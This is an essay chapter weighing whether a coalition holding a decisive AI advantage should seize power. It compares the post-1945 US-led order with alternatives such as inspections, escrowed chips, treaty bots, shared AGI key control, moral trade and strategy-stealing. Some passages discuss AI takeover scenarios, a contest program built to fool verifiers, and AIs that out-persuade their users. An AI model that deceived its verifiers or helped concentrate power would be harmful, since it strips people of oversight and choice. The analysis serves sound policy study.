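The historian Paul Kennedy estimated that American factories made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945, and that the US government held almost two-thirds of the world's gold reserves. The American share of all output, including farming and services, was smaller. The economic historian Angus Maddison put it at about 27 per cent in 1950, after other countries had begun to recover. The United States also had 12 million people in uniform, the largest navy and, until 1949, the only atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union had an army of similar size, and most American soldiers went home within two years.

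In July 1944, representatives of 44 governments met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to found the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for reconstruction and development. A year later, the United Nations Charter banned the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. It gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China a veto in the Council. When smaller countries objected to the veto, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show that they would destroy it if they persisted.

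From 1948 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, on condition that the recipients plan their recovery together. It had also invited the Soviet Union and its neighbours, but Stalin refused and made the neighbours refuse too. In 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO, promising to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

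The United States also ruled the countries it had defeated. In February 1946, American officers in Tokyo drafted a constitution for Japan in about a week. The occupation ended in 1952, and the Japanese have never amended the text. West Germans wrote their own Basic Law, but the American, British and French military governors set conditions and had to approve it. West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955. The United States did better than most of the coup leaders in Bermeo's study, because it gave back power it could have kept for longer. It did keep military bases in both countries.

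The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which American and Soviet diplomats largely drafted together, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Those five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members promised never to acquire such weapons. The treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

| Institution | How it limited the United States | What the United States kept |
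|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank | It shared decisions with other members and promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price | The most votes, enough to block major changes |
| United Nations | The Charter's ban on force applied to it too | A veto over any action against it |
| NATO | It promised to help defend its allies, and decisions needed everyone's agreement | The right to decide what help to send, and an American as supreme commander in Europe |
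| Non-Proliferation Treaty | It promised to negotiate disarmament | Its arsenal, with no deadline for giving it up |

An earlier test for telling rules from control is whether the rules also constrain the state that enforces them. The rules of the post-1945 order did constrain the United States, but less than they constrained almost everyone else.

### Why a dominant power might tie its own hands

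In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) compares the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to build an order they will accept. Weaker states fear being dominated or abandoned, so the winner has to convince them that it will do neither.

In Ikenberry's account, the winner does this by joining institutions that limit its own freedom. It gives up some of what it could take today, and in return the others accept rules that suit it and should still hold when it is weaker. Such institutions "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses a dispute knows that its loss is limited and temporary. Democracies can make these bargains more credibly because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and have chances to influence them, which Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities".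 In 1815, by contrast, a proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because the states involved, most of them autocracies, couldn't make binding commitments.

An example with invented numbers shows why the leader might gain from restraint. Suppose it expects to dominate for 20 years and then be an ordinary power for 30. If it exploits the others, it gets 70 a year while it dominates and 20 a year afterwards, when they are free to shut it out, for a total of 2,000. If it shares power from the start, it gets 45 a year throughout, or 2,250, so restraint is better. But if it expects to dominate for all 50 years, exploitation is worth 3,500. With these figures, restraint is better only if the leader expects its dominance to last less than 25 years.

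Ikenberry argues that a more dominant state is better able to build institutions because it can give up more now in return for later benefits. That is plausible for a state that will eventually decline. But a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage might never decline, and then it would have no selfish reason to share power. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that the hypothetical coalition would behave as the United States did.

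In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry distinguished ruling through rules, which also bind the leader, from ruling through relationships, in which the leader makes a separate bargain with each weaker state. The United States relied more on rules in Western Europe and more on relationships in East Asia, where it signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others. It therefore ran several orders, which differed widely in how equal they were.

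Ikenberry's main evidence is that the order among the industrial democracies outlived the Cold War. Many realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, had expected NATO to weaken and countries such as Germany and Japan to start balancing against the United States. Neither had happened by the time the book appeared. Ikenberry admits that the theory is hard to test on the years before 1989, because fear of the Soviet Union also held the allies together. He also says that the United States tried to lock other states in while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible". Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central claim that institutions such as NATO can bind the state that leads them.

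In *Empire by Invitation?*, the historian Geir Lundestad (1986) offers a simpler explanation, that the order succeeded because Europeans had asked for it. He argues that American influence grew more strikingly than Soviet influence in the first years after the war, since the Soviet Union had little influence beyond its border areas. But Western European governments wanted American money and troops, and often asked for more than Washington at first wanted to give. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, was pressing for an Atlantic alliance more than a year before NATO existed.

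An invitation from a government means most if voters chose that government freely. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* describes how the United States intervened openly and secretly to help the Christian Democrats win Italy's 1948 election. The Soviet Union was backing the other side. The Christian Democrats won, and Italy joined NATO the next year. They might well have won without American help, but the invitation came from a government the United States had helped to elect.

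### Elections and governments that the United States tried to change

Italy was one of many such cases. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, counted the times between 1946 and 2000 when the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to decide another country's election. An act counted only if it was intended to help or hurt one side and involved a significant expense or risk, such as paying for a campaign or risking a quarrel if the act became public. Friendly remarks about a candidate and ordinary election monitoring did not count.

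Levin found 117 interventions, 81 of them American and 36 Soviet or Russian. They affected about one in nine of the 937 competitive national elections held in those years. Almost two-thirds of the interventions were secret. In the Philippines in 1953, the methods included drugging a candidate just before a major press conference. Levin (2025) extended the data to 2014 in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, and this version contains 37.4 per cent more cases.

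The totals don't show that the Soviet Union respected other countries' choices more than the United States did. The 937 elections don't include those in countries like East Germany or Bulgaria, where voters had no real choice and Moscow therefore had no need to meddle. Levin also had to rely heavily on one defector's notes for Soviet operations, while American investigations and archives have revealed a great deal about the CIA.

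Two of Levin's other findings are more troubling for the idea of an open order. The United States intervened most often in the elections of Italy (eight times) and Japan (five times), both central members of the order that Ikenberry describes as consensual. And although officials often said they had meddled because the other side was doing so, Levin found only seven elections in which both powers intervened. He allows that officials may sometimes have been mistaken about their rival's plans.

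The average election intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points, enough to reverse half of the American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012. Secret interventions also weaken Ikenberry's argument about voice, because a government can't object through official channels to something it doesn't know about.

Levin left out coups, such as those the United States backed in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, as he explained to WXXI News (2016). The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke included them in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), along with attempts to replace a foreign government by killing its leader or secretly helping dissidents. She found 64 secret American attempts and six open ones between 1947 and 1989. Some of the secret ones involved money for election candidates, so adding her total to Levin's would count some cases twice. She has no matching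 count for the Soviet Union, which used its army to impose governments on much of Eastern Europe and sent troops to keep them in power in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

O'Rourke sorts the operations into three types. Offensive operations target a government that is already hostile, hegemonic operations keep a weaker state subordinate, and preventive operations aim to stop a government from becoming a threat later. Preventive operations follow the same reasoning as protective preemption.

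The United States' secret attempts to replace foreign governments mostly went badly. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) discusses a finding that only 39 per cent of them replaced the leader. Over the next decade, the new governments were no less likely to get into military disputes with the United States than governments it had not targeted, and governments that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to. Targeted countries also suffered more civil wars and mass killings afterwards, though some were already unstable. The United States was most likely to succeed against weak democratic allies, which are unlikely to have been its most dangerous opponents.

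According to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review on an anti-interventionist website, O'Rourke found that the United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 secret operations, at least six of them against liberal democratic governments. Some scholars who hold that democracies don't fight one another reply, as *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* explains, that the targets were not stable, long-established democracies and that covert action isn't war. This reply may support the claim about war, but it doesn't help much here, because a country that has only just begun to choose its own governments has at least as much to lose from a secret coup as an old democracy does.

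### The critics and Ikenberry's replies

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argued in "Bound to Fail" (2019) that the Cold War order was an alliance for competing with the Soviet Union, neither liberal nor truly international. The United States was liberal within it when that was useful. After 1990, when no rival could stop it, the United States tried to build a real liberal order and failed. Countries resisted attempts to remake their politics, and many Western workers lost their jobs because of open trade, which also helped China become a rival.

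If Mearsheimer is right, American leadership was at its most tolerant because the United States had a rival, and the country became more ambitious about changing other countries' institutions once that rival was gone. That would count against a plan that begins by disarming rivals. Ikenberry replied in *A World Safe for Democracy* (2020) that the order's later troubles came partly from its success. He argued that after the Cold War it spread to countries that didn't share the original members' commitments, so it needed better management more than replacement.

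In *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020), Patrick Porter objects that the order's admirers remember its institutions and forget the violence that went with them, including coups, the war in Vietnam and support for dictators. He argues that a dominant power always exempts itself from its own rules when they matter most, so coercion was part of how the order worked. Ikenberry doesn't deny the coercion, but he answers that every great power has used it and that the order is fairly compared only with others that have actually existed.

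Both have a point. Porter is right that we can't assume the order would have lasted without the coups. But even if every order is partly coercive, the degree of coercion matters, and Western Europeans were plainly freer under American leadership than Eastern Europeans were under Soviet rule.

In *The End of American World Order* (2014), Amitav Acharya argues that for most of its history the US-led order covered the West and a few allies, while the Soviet bloc, China and India stayed largely outside. He expects a "multiplex" world, named after cinemas that show several films at once, in which no single country sets the rules. Inderjeet Parmar goes further in "The US-led Liberal Order: Imperialism by Another Name?" (2018), arguing that the order served a transatlantic elite, carried over racial assumptions from the European empires, and offered rising countries a place mainly by winning over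 their elites.

Ikenberry concedes that the order was entangled with empire and racial hierarchy as it developed. He replies that people who fought them used the order's language and institutions, and that rising powers mostly want more authority inside those institutions. This is partly true, since colonized peoples did make good use of the United Nations. But when its General Assembly called for a rapid end to colonialism in 1960, the United States abstained, so the order doesn't deserve all the credit for what others did with it.

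### How open was it in practice?

Members kept very different institutions at home. Britain nationalized its coal mines and railways and founded the National Health Service while receiving American aid. French planners set targets for industry, and Japanese officials steered credit to companies they favoured. Governments opened their trade but kept enough control over money and capital to protect domestic jobs and welfare, a bargain the political scientist John Ruggie called "embedded liberalism". Poorer countries had less freedom to choose their own policies, and from the 1980s the IMF often made its loans conditional on selling state companies and cutting public spending.

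The order was much less open to communism. The Communists left the French and Italian governments in May 1947, to Washington's relief, and Washington could suspect any government that redistributed land or took over foreign companies of communism, as it did in Guatemala and Iran. Right-wing dictatorships could still be members. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO, and Greece stayed in the alliance while colonels ruled it from 1967 to 1974. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the same split in US policy from President Carter to President Trump, with hostility towards some autocracies and warmth towards others.

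The United States did not oppose communist governments solely because of their doctrine. After Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, the United States sent it aid and did not try to overthrow its government, although it did try to overthrow the communist government of neighboring Albania. In practice, it judged governments more by whether they helped Moscow than by whether they were illiberal. A protective order based on which side governments took would have little to do with keeping questions about values open.

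The United States has a mixed record of restraining itself when restraint hurt its interests. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they did. By contrast, when Hungary's government tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet tanks crushed it within days. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them.

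But in 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold because American gold reserves were running low. He did not consult the IMF first. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. From 2017 it also blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, so by the end of 2019 the body could no longer hear cases.

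In the steel case, the European Union was about to retaliate with more than $2 billion in tariffs of its own, while Nicaragua could do nothing comparable. The rules bound the United States best when somebody else was strong enough to punish it for breaking them. France had no such power in 1966, so this can't be the whole explanation, but the coalition would be removing other actors' ability to retaliate, which was one of the main things that made American promises reliable.

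Other countries could revise the rules, within limits. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government in Beijing, although the United States had fought to keep a place for Taiwan. In 1974 developing countries used their majority in the Assembly to call for a new economic order, but the rich countries conceded little. In 1989 the World Bank's members raised the majority needed to amend its charter from 80 to 85 per cent, so the United States kept its veto over amendments as its share of the votes fell below 20 per cent. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give rising economies more votes, but the change could not take effect until the US Congress approved it in late 2015. By then China had founded its own development bank, and Britain, Germany and France had joined it against American advice.

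### American policy in 2025 and 2026

Ikenberry expected the rules to outlast American dominance, but he wrote less about what would happen if an American government no longer wanted them. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, he ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN treaty on climate change that the Senate had approved in 1992. The National Security Strategy published in December 2025 said that the United States would no longer be "propping up the entire world order like Atlas".

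In April 2025 Trump declared an emergency and imposed tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every country, well above limits the United States had accepted at the WTO. In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela without Security Council approval and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Two weeks later, Trump threatened eight European allies with tariffs unless Denmark, a founding member of NATO, agreed to sell Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary-general and a fall in the stock market.

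In 1945, weaker states feared that the United States would either abandon them or dominate them. By January 2026, it was giving them reason to fear both. In a speech at Davos that month, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called the change a rupture. He said that countries like his had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, but had gone along with it because American power provided real benefits.

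Some of the restraints on American power held, though most of those were domestic. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used to impose tariffs didn't allow them, but he ordered a temporary worldwide tariff under a different law the same day. A law passed in 2023 bars any president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. These restraints partly support Ikenberry's view that democracies make more reliable promises. They also show how much the rest of the world depends on judges and legislators whom only Americans elect or appoint.

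The administration hasn't rejected the whole order. In April 2025 its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States wanted to expand its leadership in the IMF and World Bank, where it still has the most votes. In some areas, other countries have carried on without the United States. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics. The United States had helped negotiate it under President Biden but pulled out of the talks in January 2025. An order that keeps working after its leader withdraws is some evidence for Ikenberry's view, but it is too early to tell how long this one will keep working.

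### A war that others began, and a rival that remained

The United States did not start the war that made it dominant. Ikenberry compares the power a state gains from winning such a war to a windfall. By 1945 Germany and Japan had attacked much of the world, their governments had surrendered, and many countries saw the Americans as liberators. The hypothetical coalition would have caused the upheaval itself by disarming a rival that had not yet attacked anyone. Other countries would have much more reason to fear it from the start, and it would have to reassure them with promises after just showing that it could break them.

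The Soviet Union's survival also affected how the United States behaved. Fear of the Soviets made Europeans willing to accept American leadership. Competition with them gave Washington a reason to treat Europeans well, but also an excuse for many of the coups. Comparing the years before and after 1991 doesn't settle which effect was larger. With no serious rival left, NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, both without the Security Council's approval. But the Vietnam War, which killed far more people than either, came at the height of the rivalry.

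We cannot observe what would have happened if the United States had withdrawn in 1945, or if several equal powers had written the rules together. Western Europe and Japan became richer and more democratic under American leadership, but they had educated populations and industrial experience, and might have recovered under other arrangements. Guatemalans had an elected government until 1954, then endured decades of dictatorship and civil war. Whether the order kept the future open therefore depends a great deal on where people lived.

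## What can cautious actors do short of taking power?

The case for taking power first depends on the claim that only dominance can prevent a permanent loss. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three conditions, any of which could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that almost nobody wants but that give their users a competitive advantage. Independent states could ban them by agreement, if they coordinated well enough. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. Seizing power is one way to create a world government, so supporters of seizing power have to show that agreement and defence would both fail.

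Assadi fears what he calls an *evolutionary future*, in which competition produces a world almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over land.

On this definition, a fanatic who conquered the world and ruled it forever would have prevented an evolutionary future, because somebody would have chosen the result. A world government therefore keeps the future open only if the right people run it, while agreements and good defences can work against both blind competition and a conqueror. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting world government.

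He also shows how to combine the chances that each condition fails, and the coalition can do the same for its alternatives to seizing power. Suppose an agreement has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the rival, and defences have a 20 per cent chance if there is no agreement. The chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. If the rival would have a 75 per cent chance of taking over without either, trying both lowers that to 42 per cent. In the original break-even case, seizing power was the better choice only if the rival's chance was above 68 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but any estimate of the rival's chances that leaves out the alternatives is too high.

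### Holding back while others do

Under *conditional restraint*, the coalition would hold back as long as it could verify that its rival was doing the same. This suits a trust dilemma, but the coalition would have to detect cheating early enough to respond.

Suppose inspectors visit every three months and have an even chance of finding a secret project each time. A project that needs a year to give the rival a decisive lead has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through all four inspections undetected, while one that needs only three months has a 50 per cent chance. So conditional restraint is safer if governments also agree to limit the number of advanced chips in each country, because a secret project would then need longer to produce a decisive lead.

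Inspectors also raise false alarms. If each visit to an honest country had a 5 per cent chance of producing one, ten years of quarterly visits would have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one. A coalition that started racing at the first alarm would very probably be racing against a country that had kept its word. It would do better to answer an alarm with a closer inspection, and to resume work in small, reversible steps.

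Assadi takes an example of successful restraint from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They policed the system themselves, without help from the state. Assadi also mentions the campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

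Both examples involved an easier problem than the coalition's. A fisher who cheated gained a day's catch and had to face his neighbours the next morning. Manufacturers found substitutes for most uses of CFCs. But a government that cheats on an AI agreement might gain power over everyone who could have punished it.

### Making an agreement binding

Governments can make their promises credible by putting up a deposit. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining a climate treaty should place large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke the rules. Assadi thinks peace treaties could work the same way. But no sum of money would deter a government that expected to control the whole world economy after it cheated. A better deposit would be something the government needed to win, such as its most advanced chips, kept at sites it couldn't enter without other countries' consent.

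Rivals might also build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement on both of them. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design. Assadi illustrates the risk with the Underhanded C Contest, which invites programmers to write code that looks honest to expert reviewers but isn't. The 2015 task was to write software to check whether an object that a country offered for dismantling was a real nuclear warhead. The winning program could change how much of the data it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country using it could have got credit for destroying weapons that it still had.

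Programming languages that allow mathematical proofs of correctness might have prevented this trick, though the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved. Agreements are probably most reliable when each side can check something simple with its own instruments, such as how much electricity a data centre uses. That kind of check would be much less useful if developers learned to train dangerous systems on a few scattered machines.

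### Sharing control of the most powerful systems

Rivals could also build AGI together, so that none of them had it alone. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else.

The members could divide control of the system. One country might host the chips, but the model would run only if several others entered their keys. If five countries held keys and any four could run the system, one corrupt government couldn't misuse it alone, but four could use it against the fifth. If the system needed all five keys, the others couldn't use it against a member, but any member could block its use, even in an emergency. The host could still try to seize the chips, so the members would want to spread them across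 several countries.

The project's membership matters more than its voting rules. If only the coalition's twelve governments took part, the rival would still see the project as a takeover. If the rival joined from the start, it would have much less reason to attack or race. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because America would have kept its bombs until the controls worked, and the rival would have the same objection if the coalition offered to share AGI only after building it. Even a project that included both sides would concentrate enormous power, and countries outside it would have to trust all its members.

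### Offering value-confident actors a share

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes exchanges in which people with different moral views each get more of what they think matters. Someone who cares most about animals might give money to fight poverty if a friend who cares most about poverty stops eating meat. Each has to trust that the other will keep the bargain and wouldn't have done the same thing without it.

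MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this idea to the far future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will come to agree on the right values, but they think groups with different values could trade so that each gets most of what it wants. For example, people who care mainly about life near Earth could keep the solar system and leave distant galaxies to people who want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is.

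What share would the coalition's rival accept? Suppose the rival thinks it has an even chance of winning everything and will otherwise get nothing.

- If twice as large a share is worth twice as much to it, it needs more than half of the future before it will give up the gamble.
- If the worth of a share rises only with its square root, a quarter is worth half as much as everything, so anything above a quarter is better than the gamble.
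- If it can't bear anyone anywhere living in error, no share is large enough.

Even a completely fanatical rival may accept a bargain if it mainly wants to govern its own people in its own way. But it will want to be sure that the coalition can't take back its share later, and the coalition will want to be sure that the rival won't use that share to conquer the rest. Strong defences on both sides would help. Threats could also ruin such bargains, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn. A group that learned that others would make concessions to prevent suffering might threaten to cause some.

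The bargain would harm the people living in the rival's share, because the coalition would give away their chance to choose, and their descendants' too. A right to leave would reduce this harm, but the rival might not accept it. Still, the bargain would leave most of the future open, and it wouldn't require a war.

### Gathering resources without deciding what they are for

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers whether humans could compete with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The assumption is that a similarly sized group of humans can copy any strategy such a system uses to gain influence over the long-run future. The humans would end up with a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power they can decide how to use later.

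Suppose value-confident actors hold 1 per cent of the world's resources. Everyone else can be divided into 99 groups of the same size. If each group uses the same methods as the value-confident one, then by symmetry it should end up with about as much influence, so together the 99 should keep about 99 per cent. Christiano took this argument from another researcher, Jessica Taylor.

If the assumption holds, the coalition could build the same factories, chips and alliances as its rival without yet deciding what to use them for. The selection argument would then fail even if no one disarmed anyone else.

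Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail:

- People may not know how to build an AI that gathers resources for them and then hands over control.
- Humans need air and food and can die in a plague, so a machine could fight in ways that they can't safely copy.
- An AI might be better at talking people out of their values than people are at changing its goals.
- People who care little about the distant future will spend resources that their competitors save.

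Some of these problems are less worrying when the competitor is a government, because its leaders also need to eat and to control their own AI. But a government that is confident in its values can give its AI fixed goals and leave it alone, while a cautious one has to keep asking people what they want.

In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and so will lose to AI systems that pursue their own goals without interference from users. He also thought copying others' strategies might not be enough if the most valuable opportunities went to whoever acted first. Christiano added another way strategy-stealing could fail, which is that people might hand their resources to an AI that seemed trustworthy at the time. Dai concluded that if strategy-stealing didn't work, it would make more sense either to seek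 a lead big enough to take over the world or to get governments to coordinate.

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* gives a small game in which a player loses even though it can copy its opponent's every move. A moves first, then B. On its turn, each player can pass, surrender, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Both players value their own victory at 3 and a shared loss at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0.

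B will press the button if it gets the chance, since pressing is worth 1.8 to it and passing is worth 1.5. Passing is therefore worth only 1.2 to A. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering immediately is worth 2, so A surrenders.

A cautious actor could easily be in A's position. If it suspects that its rival's values might be right, it will see some value in the rival's victory, and a rival that knows this can win by being willing to risk disaster. To prevent this, the cautious actor would have to remove the button, for example with an agreement that keeps both sides from taking the dangerous step. Building more factories won't help.

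Copying also has to lead to a point where the coalition can safely stop. Assadi describes groups that compete hard until nobody can threaten them and only then start living by their own values. The Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them, until ocean navigation improved. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. The coalition could still spend more on secure software, hidden nuclear forces and protection against disease, and share what it safely could with other countries. Most of this would make its neighbours safer too, unlike a machine for disarming rivals.

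### Many small steps instead of one large act

After criticizing plans for a pivotal act, Critch offered an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). He thought humanity did need a large change in direction, but that many institutions could each carry out part of it. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running dangerous AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a *pivotal process* if several states and companies designed and installed different parts. Critch thought a process would frighten other laboratories and armies less and could happen piece by piece.

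Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less alarming than burning the world's GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. Other commenters pointed out that software able to recognize a dangerous AI would probably be complicated enough to hack. They also asked what would happen if the suspect computer was in Russia or China, or if the alarm was false.

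Several countries could each run such a system on their own territory without ruling anyone else. The disagreement is about the countries that refuse to run one.

Speed is the more serious problem if Yudkowsky is right that careless laboratories will soon catch up with the leader. Critch has a partial answer, because institutions can start on a process today, while a pivotal act has to wait for the AGI that will carry it out. But more than four years after he wrote, nothing like the immune system he described exists. The coalition, with two years left, couldn't rely on a process that had barely begun.

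### What companies and governments tried in 2026

The most prominent attempt to slow the AI race came from a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in it. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

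Anthropic adopted the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company would have them too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reported that Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, endorsed pacing but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back might prevent some misuse, but it would do little to prevent a seizure of power, because the companies would still have the stronger systems and fewer outsiders would know what those systems could do.

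Evaluators can check whether a company is following its own safety practices. This is better than taking the company's word for it, but it doesn't limit how fast the company develops AI, and it wouldn't reassure the Chinese government unless that government trusted the evaluators. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports keeping advanced chips from China. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to slow down while staying ahead.

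In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic still races to build superintelligence to set a good example, which pushes its competitors to race as well. He added that a company could set the same example from second place. This objection is hard to answer, though others might stop paying attention to a company that fell far behind.

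Governments acted too. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

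Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying, more broadly, that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

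| Step | Where it stood in late November 2026 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | The company had adopted them | The evaluators could check its practices, and the public could check what they published |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Altman had promised them | Whether OpenAI gave them the promised access |
| Limits on the speed of progress | Amodei had proposed them | Nothing, until companies or governments agreed on a limit |
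| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments had agreed to talk | Whether they met, but not whether either hid an incident |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent had described a spoken agreement | Nothing, without a published text or inspections |

None of this is conditional restraint between the two countries. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with their competition, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Still, a working incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and inspectors would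 need some such contact between governments before they could start work.

### If every alternative fails

Suppose the coalition has tried all of this and has three months left. The rival has refused inspections, a place in a joint project and a guaranteed share of the future. Other countries have seen evidence that the rival is preparing to disarm its neighbours. The coalition's defences won't hold, but the coalition has found a way to disable the machines the rival would use.

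The coalition could disable only those machines and leave the rival's government, territory and ordinary defences alone. It could also give up the power to do the same to anyone else. To do so, it could put its own comparable machines under the control of a group of countries outside the coalition, including some that distrust it, and give them the means to switch the machines off. It would need to do this before acting, because nobody could force it to after it had won. It could also deposit compensation with these countries, which would pay the rival's citizens if investigators found that the evidence had been wrong.

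If the coalition objects that telling so many governments about the plan would warn the rival, it could hand over control of its own machines weeks earlier, as a general safeguard, without revealing any target. It might also fear that a third country would exploit its weakness. The outside group could let it use the machines to defend itself, but the group might be too slow or divided to agree in time.

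A limited act like this would probably only delay the rival. If the rival could rebuild in two years, the coalition would have that long to strengthen its defences and offer better terms, and might then face the same decision again. Giving up its machines would leave countries that had threatened nobody with less reason to fear that they were next, though someone who thinks restraint always loses would say the coalition should have kept them and stopped the rival permanently.
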